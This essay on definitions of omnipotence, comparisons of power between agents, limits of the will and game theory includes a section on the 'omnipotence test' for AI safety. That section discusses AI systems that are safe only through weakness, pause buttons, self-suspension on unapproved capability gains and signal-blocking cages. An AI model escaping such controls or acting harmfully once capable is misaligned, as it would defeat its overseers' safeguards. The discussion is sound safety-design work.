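# Whether a far more capable agent with conflicting goals reliably prevails over weaker agents

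## What it means for an agent to be all-powerful

An agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to bring them about, such as a person, a state or an AI system. People often assume that when two agents want incompatible things, the far more powerful one gets its way. If they are right, an all-powerful agent should win every conflict. Checking this takes a definition of "all-powerful", and most of the careful work on one comes from the philosophy of religion, where being all-powerful, or omnipotent, is one of the traditional attributes of God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* requires a definition to describe something as impressive as the word suggests, avoid contradicting itself, and fit the rest of the religious view it belongs to. Most proposed definitions fail at least one of the first two requirements.

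On the broadest definition, an omnipotent agent can do anything, even make contradictions true. René Descartes held this view and wrote that God could have made it false that twice four is eight. Nearly all other philosophers have looked for a narrower definition. Modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, raises a problem for Descartes's view. If God could make 2 × 4 equal 9, then possibly God does so. Necessarily, if God does so, then 2 × 4 equals 9. It follows that 2 × 4 could equal 9, which Descartes did not accept and could not easily avoid. Geach (1973) recalled in *Omnipotence* that each year two or three of his undergraduates studying Descartes embraced the view and protested when he called it incoherent.

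### Able to perform any action

Under a narrower definition, an agent is omnipotent if it can perform any action that is not self-contradictory. An omnipotent agent then need not be able to draw a round square, but it must still be able to make a stone that it cannot lift.

The paradox of the stone is an argument that no agent can be omnipotent, because an agent either cannot make a stone too heavy for it to lift, or can make one and then cannot lift it. The paradox is serious only for an agent that is omnipotent at every moment and could not be otherwise, which is what theologians have usually claimed for God. An agent that merely happens to be omnipotent loses no power by being able to make the stone until it uses that ability. It can leave the stone unmade and stay omnipotent, or make it and stop being omnipotent.

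George Mavrodes tried to dissolve the paradox in 1963 by arguing that "a stone an omnipotent being cannot lift" is a contradiction, so omnipotence does not require the ability to make one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "a stone its maker cannot lift" contains no contradiction, and that the definition covers making one. Geach used a plainer version, which is making a thing that its maker cannot afterwards destroy. Humans have done this, so it is possible. Either God cannot do it, or he can and could then face an object he cannot destroy.

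The puzzle reflects a disagreement about whether power should include the ability to give it up. Lebens (2023), in *Omnipotence*, reports that Richard Swinburne and Dean Zimmerman think an omnipotent being should be able to limit itself. Lebens has the opposite intuition because he considers this ability a vulnerability.

Actions that don't involve stones can raise the same difficulty. An omnipotent agent could not come to know that it has never been omnipotent, because that is false, though most people could come to know this about themselves. *Maximal Power* (Flint and Freddoso, 1983) gives the case of Smith, who, for reasons unrelated to weakness, cannot say something that only Jones is saying at that moment.

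One repair is to call an agent omnipotent if it can perform any action that it is logically possible for *that agent* to perform. Smith is then no longer disqualified by being unable to do what only Jones can do. But the definition also counts Mr McEar as omnipotent, a hypothetical man who can scratch his ear and for whom no other action is logically possible.

### McEar, and getting whatever one wants

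McEar is an imaginary being who by nature can only scratch his ear. He can perform every action that is possible for him, so the repaired definition absurdly implies that he is omnipotent.

Some defenders of the definition, including Edward Wierenga (1983), deny that a creature like McEar could exist. Oppy (2005) replies in *Omnipotence* that the objection requires only a being with some essential limits who can do everything within them, and human beings plainly have essential limits. *The All Powerful, Perfectly Good, and Free God* adds that McEar might be a counterexample even if he is impossible. On some accounts of conditionals with impossible antecedents, "if McEar existed, he would not be omnipotent" is a substantive truth, and a good definition should be consistent with it. Richard La Croix gave up on defining omnipotence in general and claimed only that an otherwise God-like being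 who met the proposed definition would be omnipotent. That may be true, but it no longer explains what omnipotence is.

The case also shows that success at getting what one wants does not measure power across agents with different wants. People often call an agent powerful when it "can do whatever it wants". If McEar's only desire is to scratch his ear, he meets that description. Someone who attempts a thousand difficult things and manages nine hundred has a success rate of 90 per cent against McEar's 100, but nobody would conclude that McEar is more powerful. The rate depends on what an agent attempts as much as on what it can do, so an agent can raise it by wanting less. To compare agents fairly, we have to ask how each would do on the same list of goals.

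Erik Wielenberg's 2000 definition counts an agent as omnipotent if a lack of power is never even part of the reason it cannot bring something about. McEar is not omnipotent on this definition, since a lack of power seems to be at least part of what limits him. But the definition uses "lack of power" to explain power, and until someone analyses that phrase, it is hard to tell whether the account is consistent.

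### Able to bring about any possible state of affairs

Many philosophers responded to the stone and to McEar by defining omnipotence in terms of results instead of actions. A state of affairs is a way things could be, such as the sky's being blue, and a possible world is a complete way things could be. Gottfried Leibniz defined an omnipotent agent as one that can bring about any possible world, and James Ross later revived this definition in a slightly different form.

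Defining omnipotence by the states of affairs an agent can bring about resolves the paradox of the stone. "Making a stone one cannot lift" describes a different feat depending on who does it, but to describe a state of affairs, we have to say who cannot lift the stone. "There is a stone that an omnipotent agent cannot lift" is impossible, so no one need be able to bring it about. An omnipotent agent can bring about "There is a stone its maker cannot lift", which is possible, by arranging for someone else to make the stone.

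This view of omnipotence has serious drawbacks. If an omnipotent agent can bring about any possible world, and no agent could bring about a world in which it never existed, then no such world is possible, and the omnipotent agent exists necessarily. Worse, on Ross's version, a state of affairs obtains if and only if the omnipotent agent effectively chooses it, and this includes every choice that other agents make. Such an agent could never lose a conflict, but only because it would choose its opponent's moves as well as its own.

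The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* lists states of affairs that are neither necessary nor impossible, but that an omnipotent agent still could not bring about. One is that a raindrop *fell*, since nobody has power over the past. Another is that Parmenides lectures for the first time, once he has already lectured. A third is that a snowflake falls and no omnipotent agent ever exists. The last, which has caused the most argument, is that Plato freely decides to write a dialogue.

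### Maximal power, given what others freely do

On the libertarian view of free will, a free choice has no prior sufficient cause, so nobody can cause another agent's free choice. In Plantinga's example, only Caesar could bring it about that he freely decided not to cross the Rubicon. Flint and Freddoso accept the libertarian view and design their definition of omnipotence to fit it.

An agent strongly actualises an outcome by causing it. An agent weakly actualises another person's free choice by putting that person in circumstances where he would in fact freely make it. For example, a mother can get her child to choose Rice Krispies by offering only Rice Krispies and a cereal he hates. Much of what people ordinarily call power is weak actualisation, such as restricting options, giving information, persuading and commanding. An omnipotent agent should have as much of this kind of power as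 any agent could.

Even so, an omnipotent agent cannot bring about every free choice that another agent could make. Suppose Jones is free to write to his wife or not, and that in his present circumstances he would freely refrain. An omnipotent agent cannot bring it about that he freely writes in those circumstances, because it cannot cause a free choice, and if it places him in the circumstances he will refrain. If it is instead false that he would freely refrain, the omnipotent agent cannot bring about his freely refraining. Either way, one possible outcome is beyond its reach, and which one it is does not depend on the omnipotent agent. Flint and Freddoso call truths about what someone would freely do in given circumstances "counterfactuals of freedom". Every agent faces a set of these that it does not control.

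Their definition can be put as follows. An agent S is omnipotent at a time t if S has the power at t to bring about any outcome p for which there is a possible world where:

- the counterfactuals of freedom that S does not control are the same as in the actual world;
- history up to t is the same;
- *someone* brings about p at t.

They do not require S to be able to bring about those counterfactuals. McEar does not count as omnipotent because the definition says "someone". If it said "S" instead, it would again require only that S be able to do what S could possibly do. Under the clause about history, an omnipotent agent need not be able to change the past.

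Both parts of the approach have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that any counterfactuals of freedom are true. If Jessica would freely accept a grant when offered one, something should connect the offer to her acceptance, but on the libertarian view the offer neither causes nor entails it. Weak actualisation depends on such truths, so if there are none, an omnipotent agent has even less control over free choices. Oppy objects that the approach counts weak actualisation too generously towards omnipotence. Someone who can get an object onto a shelf only by asking a helper to put it there is not omnipotent, even if the helper is always present and willing, because omnipotence cannot depend on having helpers.

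On this account, the letter case suggests that an omnipotent agent would win a conflict with Jones over what happens to him but could lose one over what he chooses. If the agent wants a letter on the table, it can have one, if necessary by moving Jones's hand. But if it wants Jones to write the letter *freely*, and Jones would not, it does not get what it wants.

### Perfect freedom and perfect efficacy of will

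*Understanding omnipotence* (Pearce and Pruss, 2012) defines omnipotence as having perfect freedom of will and perfect efficacy of will. People are limited both in what they can will and in carrying out what they have willed, and an omnipotent agent has neither limit. Perfect efficacy means that, for every outcome, necessarily, if the agent were to try to bring it about, the agent would intentionally bring it about.

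Requiring efficacy alone would repeat the mistake about wants, since McEar could have it if scratching his ear is the only thing he is able to try. An agent who can try to do the impossible also lacks efficacy, since the attempt would fail. The account therefore depends heavily on the requirement of free will, which is open to challenge. In *God, Über-God, and Unter-God*, Gordon (2023) notes that Pearce and Pruss take perfect freedom to entail perfect rationality, and finds that they assert this more than they argue for it. If perfect freedom were just the constant ability to do otherwise, a perfectly free agent would not have to be rational. The next section covers whether an agent who cannot will certain things, such as wrongs, is less powerful as a result.

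### Power to do everything and power over everything

Geach thought the search for a definition of omnipotence was misguided. He considered four versions of "God can do everything", from Descartes's, the strongest, to the weakest, and rejected them all. The weakest is that God can bring about any future event that it is logically possible for God to bring about. Geach's counterexample is that once God has promised that Israel will be saved, he can neither undo the promise nor break it, so he can no longer let Israel perish.

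Geach replaced omnipotence, the ability to do everything, with almightiness, which is power *over* everything. An almighty God is the source of whatever power creatures have, and they keep it only as long as he wills. Nobody can deceive, evade or frustrate him, and he never tries and fails. No creature can "compete with God in power, even unsuccessfully". There may be a great many things such a God cannot do, but none of them gives an opponent a chance against him.

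This second notion is closer to what people mean when they say that the stronger side gets its way. An agent with an enormous range of abilities could still be thwarted by someone with the one ability needed to stop it, and an agent that lacks many abilities could still never be thwarted. Geach's God wins every conflict because his opponents' power comes from him, which is a fact about the relation between the two sides that a list of God's abilities would not show.

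Geach explained almightiness more by illustration than by definition. In *Who is almighty?*, Kodaj (2019) argues that this explanation does not yield a workable definition. Kodaj supplies one on Geach's behalf and claims that it is immune to the logical puzzles about omnipotence.

### Comparing two agents

None of these definitions says how to rank two agents who both fall short of omnipotence. Two principles look like a good start. Oppy stated the idea behind them and Gordon made them explicit:

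- *Maximality*: if there could be an agent more powerful than x, then x is not omnipotent.
- *Dominance*: if x can do everything y can do, and more besides, then x is more powerful than y.

Dominance and Maximality both seem close to undeniable, but together they produce a puzzle. On the traditional view, God cannot act immorally, act irrationally or believe falsely. A hypothetical "Über-God" would have all of God's abilities and could also do these three things. By Dominance, Über-God would be more powerful than God, so by Maximality, God is not omnipotent.

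The usual defence is that omnipotence doesn't require doing the impossible, and that it is impossible for God to do these things. Gordon answers with "Unter-God", who is like God except that by nature he cannot move red objects. By the same defence Unter-God would count as omnipotent, but nobody would call him that. The defender has to explain why God's inabilities are compatible with omnipotence when Unter-God's is not. Gordon says the attempts he examines fail, but he doesn't claim that no explanation is possible.

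Gordon's own argument also has a gap, which he acknowledges. No agent literally has all of another's abilities, because only agent A can write A's autobiography. Dominance therefore has to concern a restricted set of abilities, and Gordon looks for the right one. He first tries general abilities, those that can be described without mentioning a particular person or thing. This fails because God can lift a stone *while being necessarily omniscient* and Über-God cannot. He then tries general abilities to perform basic actions, those an agent performs without doing something else first, such as moving a finger.

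Defining power by basic abilities alone fails because power also depends on an agent's surroundings. Two imaginary characters, Tip and Tap, have the same bodily skills, except that Tap can also wiggle a toe in a way Tip cannot. Tap is shut in a bare room, and Tip is shut in a room full of switches for the lights, the heating and much else. Tap has more basic abilities, but Tip is far more powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly defines power as ability plus opportunity, so an agent with the greatest possible ability would not be omnipotent if circumstances kept it from using that ability.

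Abilities also differ in more than range. Gordon adds reliability (how often an attempt succeeds), robustness (how well the ability survives bad conditions) and quality (how good the performance is). Under his revised principle, x is more powerful than y if, over the right set of abilities, x is better on at least one of these four dimensions and at least equal on the rest. Nobody has yet said what the right set is. Gordon calls the argument from Über-God promising but not conclusive, and remains confident that someone will find the missing principle.

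The revised principle often doesn't rank one agent above another. Gordon describes two baseball pitchers. One throws four kinds of pitch and succeeds about half the time; the other throws only three of the four and succeeds almost every time. The first has more range, but the second is more reliable, so neither dominates. The same happens whenever each of two agents can do something the other cannot, because neither set of abilities contains the other and Dominance applies in neither direction. Ranking them would require deciding how much each ability is worth, which depends on what the abilities are for.

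The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that one agent may be more powerful overall than another because it can bring about more states of affairs, even though the other can bring about some that it cannot. Oppy points out that counting states of affairs fails when both totals are infinite. Suppose one agent can make any whole number of stones and another can make only even numbers of them. The first can do everything the second can and more, but the two collections are the same size, so counting would rank the agents as equally powerful.

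Oppy also considers defining an omnipotent agent as one that no other agent dominates, but he finds this too weak because two specialists with quite different skills could both qualify. He thinks it is better to define one as an agent that can do everything any similarly placed agent could do, though he says only that this definition may be right.

### Two omnipotent agents and one feather

Suppose there are two omnipotent agents, Dick and Jane. Dick tries to move a feather and Jane tries to keep it still. In the telling of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the natural thing to say is that neither has any effect on the feather. But then Dick is powerless to move a feather and Jane is powerless to keep one motionless, and neither of them is omnipotent after all. Baillie and Hagen (2008), in *There cannot be two omnipotent beings*, reach the same conclusion. In terms of efficacy the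 argument runs:

1. If two agents both had perfect efficacy of will, they could will opposite things about the same object.
2. If they did, at least one of them would will something that did not happen.
3. That agent would not have perfect efficacy of will.
4. So there cannot be two such agents.

One reply denies the first step by suggesting that the two wills necessarily agree, so no contest over the feather could arise. A post on the philosophy blog Trinities attributes to Swinburne the view that several omnipotent beings could exist who could never clash. Baillie and Hagen reject this. As Gordon reports their reasoning, if Barney wills that a stone stay put and Fred's will must match his, then Fred has lost the power to move it. Gordon thinks this confuses "will not" with "cannot", because if Fred willed the stone to move, it would move, since Barney would have willed it too. His rebuttal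 seems right on this point. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the idea of two wills that *necessarily* always agree highly questionable, and the reply does not settle who would prevail in a conflict, because it rules conflict out.

Another reply is that two omnipotent beings can clash and both remain omnipotent. Mele and Smith, in *The New Paradox of the Stone*, read the stone paradox as a contest between God at one time and God at another, then consider two omnipotent beings competing at the same moment. In their view, the two wills may sometimes cancel out, because power does not guarantee success against an equal. Baillie and Hagen answer that this argument proves too much, because it would also count an utterly powerless being as omnipotent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is that, on its definition of power, omnipotence requires both ability and opportunity, and a blocked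 agent has only the ability. Werner, in *Some Omnipotent Beings!*, defends the possibility of more than one omnipotent being, though he claims only to rebut a single argument against it, the one he thinks comes naturally.

If the feather in the feather case starts out lying still, with no draught in the room, Dick and Jane cancel each other out and it stays still, as Jane wanted. She prevails because the world was already as she wanted it, although she did not bring about the outcome and is no more powerful than Dick.

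Oppy describes a case in which the agents are unequal. A perfectly good creator makes a second being of similar power and wisdom who is less than perfectly good. The creator ensures that whenever their wills clash, neither prevails and events carry on as if neither had willed anything. The second being can do everything its maker can and some things its maker's goodness rules out, so by Dominance it is the more powerful of the two, even though it never wins a direct clash.

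## Being able to do what one wants and being able to do what one feels one must

In Oppy's case the creator has the strength to do anything its rival does, and only its goodness holds it back. To know what such an agent will do in a conflict, we have to know its will as well as its strength. We can distinguish two standards. An agent meets the *standard of desire* if it succeeds at whatever it wants, and the *standard of duty* if it can carry out whatever it thinks it must do, whether because of morality, an oath, a loyalty or love for someone.

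An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other:

- *Both:* A merchant wants a second ship and thinks he must repay his creditors. He has the money for both.
- *Desire only:* A dictator gets every palace and every arrest he wants. He also believes that he owes the country an election, but whenever the decree reaches his desk he cannot bring himself to sign it.
- *Duty only:* A prisoner wants to go free and cannot. The one thing he thinks he must do is keep his friends' names from his interrogators, and he can do that by staying silent.
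- *Neither:* In a famine, a hungry father thinks he must feed his children. He finds no food for them or for himself.

The dictator's case depends on what counts as wanting. If "want" covers every motive an agent has, his sense of duty means that he wants, to some degree, to hold the election, and he fails by both standards. In a narrower sense, an agent wants something only if it has made it a goal. Frankfurt (2005) draws a similar distinction in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, using the case of a father who feels a sudden impulse to shoot his beloved son. The father has the desire but rejects it, so killing his son is not one of his goals and he has no reason at all to fire. Similarly, the dictator acknowledges a duty without making it a goal.

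### "I can do no other"

In 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms called on Martin Luther to recant his writings, and he is said to have answered, "Here I stand. I can do no other." *Luther and Christian Liberty* (Forell, 1988) notes that he probably never said "Here I stand", but philosophers still use the line as their standard example of a particular kind of inability. Luther was able to speak and knew the words of a recantation. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* (Talmadge, 2004) quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that what Luther could not muster was "not the power to forbear, but the will".

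Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. An agent is under this necessity when it cares about something in such a way that it cannot bring itself to will otherwise. An addict who hates his craving may also be unable to stop, but he acts against his will, whereas Luther endorsed his own inability. For this reason, *Dimensions of Practical Necessity* (Bauer, Varga and Mieth, 2017) explains, volitional necessity need not reduce an agent's responsibility and often expresses the agent's autonomy.

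Another of Frankfurt's cases, which Sakovich (2016) discusses in *The Duty to Truthfulness*, is a mother who feels tempted to abandon her child and finds that she can't. This is probably because of how she cares about the child and about herself as its mother, and she may not be thinking of her duty at all. Another mother in the same circumstances might be able to leave. Volitional necessity is therefore different from duty, and the two can conflict. Frankfurt says that a rational person may judge an action appropriate, "or even mandated", have the power and skill to do it, and still find that he cannot go through with it. The dictator at his desk is in this position.

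Frankfurt calls such actions "unthinkable". He illustrates this with David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. A person with that preference makes no logical mistake and may reason as well as anybody. Frankfurt still calls him irrational, because he is willing to make a choice that the rest of us could not make under any circumstances. Even someone who decided to spare the world would show that something was wrong with him if he had to weigh the options first.

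Philosophers disagree about where these limits come from. Normative realists hold that some things matter in themselves, regardless of what anyone cares about, and that a sound will responds to them. Frankfurt says the limits come from what we humans cannot help caring about, which includes staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having some contact with other people. According to Sakovich's summary, John Cottingham objects that this leaves only the tautology that people care about what they care about. Even if Cottingham is right about value, Frankfurt's account still gives us reason to predict that the mother will stay.

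The dispute matters for conflicts between very different agents. If Frankfurt is right, an agent that cared about very different things from us could reason excellently and still find nothing unthinkable in what horrifies us, and we could not show it by argument that it had made a mistake. A realist can hope that a better reasoner would come to recognize what matters, but the agent would still have to be moved by what it recognized.

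Bernard Williams approached the same phenomenon through deliberation, calling the "must" practical necessity and the "cannot" moral incapacity. Roman Altshuler sets out Williams's account in a chapter of *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (Perry and Herrera, 2013). Someone who cannot get to work in five minutes, or who knows that he never finishes a paper a month early, starts from these facts when he decides what to do. With a moral incapacity, he typically thinks the case through first, then concludes "I can't do that" and so learns something about himself. For example, when a constable asks an honest butler whether his master is at home, the butler may discover that he has to say yes, although plenty of honest people would not.

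A person with a moral incapacity does not try to do the thing, whereas a person with a psychological incapacity would fail if he tried. Someone with a moral incapacity may still do the thing by accident, as when a person who could never knowingly defraud a friend signs a letter that does so. A clever opponent may therefore be able to trick an agent into doing what it could never bring itself to do knowingly.

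A person also cannot drop a moral incapacity when it becomes inconvenient, since in Williams's words "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity". Altshuler concludes that people who know the speaker well, but only they, can predict behaviour from "I cannot defraud my friend" about as reliably as from "I cannot fly by flapping my arms". Williams used "moral" broadly. In *Moral incapacity*, a 1993 essay, he wrote that being incapable of doing something may be a virtue but can also be a failing, for instance a kind of feebleness.

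Altshuler takes a counterexample from Taylor (1995), in *Moral Incapacity*, about a revolutionary who decides, after deliberating, to kill someone who has betrayed his group. He then finds that he cannot pull the trigger, so he fails by the standard of duty even though he has the gun in his hand. All his deliberation favoured shooting, so the incapacity cannot have been its conclusion. Williams answered that the deliberation need not have taken place, as long as the revolutionary had dispositions from which he could have reasoned his way to "I can't".

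Some doubt that Luther was incapable of recanting, as he may simply have refused. Clark (1999) takes up this doubt in *Moral Incapacity and Deliberation*, and his defence of moral incapacity depends on some answer to it. He also amends Williams's account so that a person can begin to attempt what he is morally incapable of doing.

Oliver Hallich is more sceptical. In the chapter that Bauer and colleagues summarise, he reads "I cannot forgive you" as a judgement that forgiving would be a sign of bad character, and he tentatively extends this reading to every statement of practical necessity. On this reading, Luther was telling the assembly that recanting would be a sign of bad character in him. His opponents could then have relied on his refusal only to the extent that this judgement governed what he did.

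### Whether an inability of the will is a lack of power

Suppose one man cannot commit an assault because he is paralysed, and another cannot because he could never bring himself to do it. We would ordinarily say that the paralysed man lacks the power and the other man has it. In *Giving Up Omnipotence*, Hill describes a Hercules who has promised not to lift any ten-pound stones and is by nature too honest to break a promise. If someone tests his strength by asking him to lift one, he will be unable to do it, and the test will not measure his strength.

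Frankfurt also argues that a will without such limits would be defective, because its decisions would be arbitrary and it would be too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this and defends an account on which people can care autonomously without such fixed limits.

Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, argues that an inability of the will can indeed be a lack of power. He considers a God who is morally perfect in every possible world, and lets E stand for an outcome so bad that moral perfection rules it out, such as the malicious torture of all innocent creatures forever. His argument has three premises:

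1. If God is necessarily morally perfect, there is no possible world in which he brings about E.
2. If God is omnipotent, he has the power to bring about E.
3. If God has the power to bring about E, there is a possible world in which he does.

It follows that God cannot be both omnipotent and necessarily morally perfect. Premise 2 rests on the same kind of comparison that Gordon makes with his Über-God, a being that has all of God's powers and can also do evil. Premise 3 comes from the libertarian view of freedom, on which someone has the power to do something only if it is possible that they do it.

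Some philosophers reject premise 2 because they think God exists in every possible world and would never allow E, which makes E impossible. Morriston's answer resembles Gordon's Unter-God. By the same reasoning, a God who by nature could not let anyone construct a thousand-sided figure would still count as omnipotent.

The strongest reply is to reject premise 3. God can make a child and a cattle prod, put them in contact and keep them there for as long as he likes, so it seems preposterous to say that he lacks the power to torture the child. He has that power but cannot bring himself to use it in any possible world, so premise 3 is false.

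One might object that God still lacks the power to make himself choose wrongly. But the defender can answer that nobody else could have the power to make God choose wrongly either. If a being called Sam is able to choose wrongly, he can make himself do so, but he still cannot make God do so.

Morriston finds this reply attractive, but he thinks it covers only part of what power involves. An agent has *conditional power* over an outcome when it would bring that outcome about if it chose to, and *basic power* when it can make that choice. The reply preserves God's conditional power over E but leaves his basic power limited.

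Conditional power is not enough for omnipotence, because a being that could do just about anything if it decided to might have a mental paralysis that keeps it from deciding. Morriston also imagines a being who cannot bring himself to cause any good, such as a sunset or a baby's smile, unless he knows that some greater evil requires it. We would not call this being all-powerful, because he is a slave to his evil passions. Morriston sees no reason to judge differently when an agent's nature compels it to do good.

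Thomas Aquinas argued that to sin is to fall short in action, so being able to sin is being liable to fail, and an agent without this liability is stronger. Morriston replies that most present-day defenders of a necessarily good God cannot say this, because they also believe that humans have a genuine power to choose evil knowingly. His objection limits who can use Aquinas's argument but does not refute it.

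Hill defends the distinction between lacking power and being unwilling against one of Morriston's later objections, but then gives it up for his own reasons. He distinguishes physical strength from the ability to lift a stone, but finds no difference between having the power to do something and being able to do it. He is also reluctant to accept powers that nobody could possibly use. He concludes that believers should stop calling God omnipotent and instead say God is as powerful as his other perfections allow. He thinks they would lose very little by this, because the two sides already agree on every particular thing God can and cannot do.

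An agent that cannot bring itself to do something will not do it, whether or not we call this a lack of power. But a change in what the agent cares about can remove this inability, while it cannot remove a physical one. A stronger Luther would still not have recanted, but he could have done so at once if he had cared about different things, because he already had everything else he needed. Similarly, a man who is harmless because he is paralysed would remain harmless after a change of heart, but a man who is harmless only because he cannot bring himself to hurt anyone would not. A weaker opponent who is safe only because of what a stronger agent cares about therefore depends on that agent continuing to care about it.

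### When duties conflict or need someone else's consent

An agent with unlimited strength and the ability to will anything could still fail to do its duty, because its duties might conflict. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) compared moral rules to the rules of a simple card game. Two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones, so when a red ace meets a black two, the two rules give different winners. Marcus argued that a set of rules is consistent as long as there are possible circumstances in which they do not clash, which means a person with consistent principles can still face a dilemma.

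More power removes many dilemmas, but not those in which fulfilling one duty means violating the other. In one of Marcus's cases, a rescuer can save only one of two twins in danger; a stronger rescuer would save both. But if a man has sworn to one brother to keep the family farm and to another to sell it by spring, he cannot keep both oaths, however strong he is. On every definition of omnipotence except Descartes's, an omnipotent agent who had sworn both would also have to break one. Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise. A powerful agent is well placed to do that, provided it acts before it has taken on both duties.

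Some philosophers deny that real dilemmas exist. They argue that if someone ought to do A and ought to do B, he ought to do both, and that a person can do whatever he ought to do. Since he cannot do both, at least one of the duties was not real. Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejected the step from two separate duties to a duty to do both. We don't have to settle this dispute to apply the standard of duty, because that standard concerns only what an agent *thinks* it must do. If the man with the farm still feels bound by both oaths, he will fail to do what he thinks he must, even if a philosopher could prove to him that only one of them was binding.

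An agent may also think it must obtain someone else's free consent. A surgeon who believes she may operate only with her patient's agreement can overpower him, but this brings her no closer to his agreement. Omnipotent agents face the same limit, as the case of Jones and his letter showed.

Forgiveness is a clear case. Suppose a man has wronged a woman and feels he must get her to forgive him. If he is strong enough, he can force her to say the words, but if she has not forgiven him, he has failed to do what he feels he must, even if she is weaker than he is in every other respect. He can apologise or make amends, which may improve his chances, but the decision remains hers. This protects her only because he cares about her forgiveness, since an equally strong agent who wanted only the words could force her to say them.

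Being able to do everything one feels one must do is no sign of strength either. An agent who feels few duties can easily carry them all out, just as McEar could satisfy all his wants because he had only one.

### Predicting what a stronger agent will do

To predict what a stronger agent will do in a conflict, we have to know what it can do, what it wants and what it will not bring itself to do. Let A be the set of actions open to the agent and U the set of actions it finds unthinkable. The agent will choose the action that best serves its goals from those in A but not in U. More capability, meaning more skill at finding and carrying out actions that serve its goals, makes A larger, and so do more resources, such as money or soldiers. But if all the added actions are also in U, the agent will behave as it did before.

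Suppose a landlord wants his flat back, and the tenant, who is dying, wants to stay. The landlord has the law, the money and the bailiffs on his side, but he cannot bring himself to put a dying man out on the street, so the tenant prevails over a much more powerful agent. If the landlord then finds a comfortable flat next door, he can bring himself to move the tenant there, even against the tenant's wishes, and the tenant loses.

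The landlord had the same scruple both times. A more capable agent is likely to find more ways around its scruples, so any particular one will tend to hinder it less. The weaker side has more reliable protection when the stronger agent finds the disputed outcome itself unthinkable, not just one way of reaching it.

Outsiders have difficulty finding out what belongs in U. Friends may be able to tell, but the revolutionary himself did not know until he tried to shoot. Opponents may wrongly trust in a scruple that gives way, or fear an attack that the stronger agent could never have ordered. The same question arises when strong states hold back some of their weapons in war. Having fewer options can even benefit an agent when its opponent knows about it, as in some games of strategy.

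### The omnipotence test

The difference between being too weak to do harm and being unwilling to do it also matters when designing AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a writer and researcher on AI risk, describes a test based on it in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. Programmers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can directly bring about any outcome it likes. If the result would be bad, only ignorance or weakness was making the system safe. In the notation above, the programmers let A contain everything and ask what would still restrain the system.

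Yudkowsky counts it as a bug if a system would fail once it became extremely powerful, even if nobody expects it to become that powerful. He compares such a bug to a fault that would make a rocket's engines explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, NASA engineers would conclude that their program was handling some more general case wrongly.

A system can pass the test without being able to use unlimited power well. It may only need to detect that something strange has happened and suspend itself. Programmers worried about a sudden gain in capability could watch for one and keep a pause button within reach, but this works only if the gain is slow enough for them to react. Yudkowsky would rather they build a system that pauses itself whenever it acquires a capability they have not yet approved. He would use physical barriers, such as a metal cage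 that blocks radio signals, as a backup in case the design fails.

In the discussion on Arbital, a commenter called Paul objected that the test may be both too demanding and unnecessary. He thought it would be good if an AI system made of many interacting parts, or a world with many AI systems, stayed safe even when one part became omniscient and the others did not, but that this was ambitious to ask for. He did not expect huge gaps in power to open up unnoticed by the AI systems that were designing new ones. He also thought people could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be to be safe. How useful it is to design for huge gaps then depends on how likely they are, which is an empirical question.

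One participant replied that if a system becomes dangerous when one part gets too far ahead of another, its designers should have made it detect this and limit the stronger part or shut down. The participant also asked what would keep the system safe if the gap did open. Another participant pointed out that Paul had called the situation unlikely and had not claimed it would be safe.

Paul's objection gives designers a reason to work on more likely dangers first, but it does not protect them if he is wrong about the gaps. The test is also hard to carry out, because nobody can give a system unlimited power and watch what it does. Designers have to use its code and its behaviour with limited power to infer what it would refuse to do with more, and even the revolutionary could not reliably predict this about himself.

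## When superior power helps and when it hurts in games of strategy

An opponent who knows what an agent is sure to do, or cannot or will not do, can plan around it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us work out when such knowledge helps the weaker side. Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, applied it to a contest between a human being and a god in *Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007; first published in 1983). He defines divine attributes such as omniscience, omnipotence and immortality as abilities within a game and works out how each changes the result. His conclusions, which he offers as aids to thought, are not based on experiments. Human players who can outguess or outlast others have some of the same abilities, and Brams allows that the analysis might extend to political power.

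### Two players with two options each

Brams uses games in which two players each have two options, so there are four possible outcomes. Each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties. The ranks give only the order, so they do not show whether a player cares more about getting 4 instead of 3 than about getting 2 instead of 1.

Each player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Many of these are the same game with the rows, the columns or the players swapped, and only 78 are distinct. In some of the 78, one outcome is best for both players, so their interests don't conflict. With that outcome fixed in one corner of the table, each player can rank the other three in six ways, which gives 36 tables. Six of them stay the same when the players trade places and the other 30 form 15 pairs of equivalent tables, so there are 21 such games.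 The remaining 57 are games of conflict, in which no outcome is best for both players.

### The paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) describes it as the usual model for opponents on a collision course. In the table, the first number in each pair is the superior driver's rank for the outcome and the second is the ordinary driver's.

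| | Ordinary driver swerves | Ordinary driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Superior driver swerves** | (3, 3) | (2, 4) |
| **Superior driver drives on** | (4, 2) | (1, 1) |

Suppose the superior driver is omniscient, in the sense that he always foresees what the other will do, and the ordinary driver knows this. The ordinary driver can reason as follows:

1. If I swerve, he will foresee it and drive on, because he prefers 4 to 3. I get 2.
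2. If I drive on, he will foresee it and swerve, because he prefers 2 to 1. I get 4.
3. So I should drive on.

The all-knowing driver has to give way because he can foresee that his opponent will drive on. Between two ordinary drivers, driving on is dangerous because the other may do the same. Against the all-knowing driver, the opponent can drive on safely, and he needs no special insight to do so.

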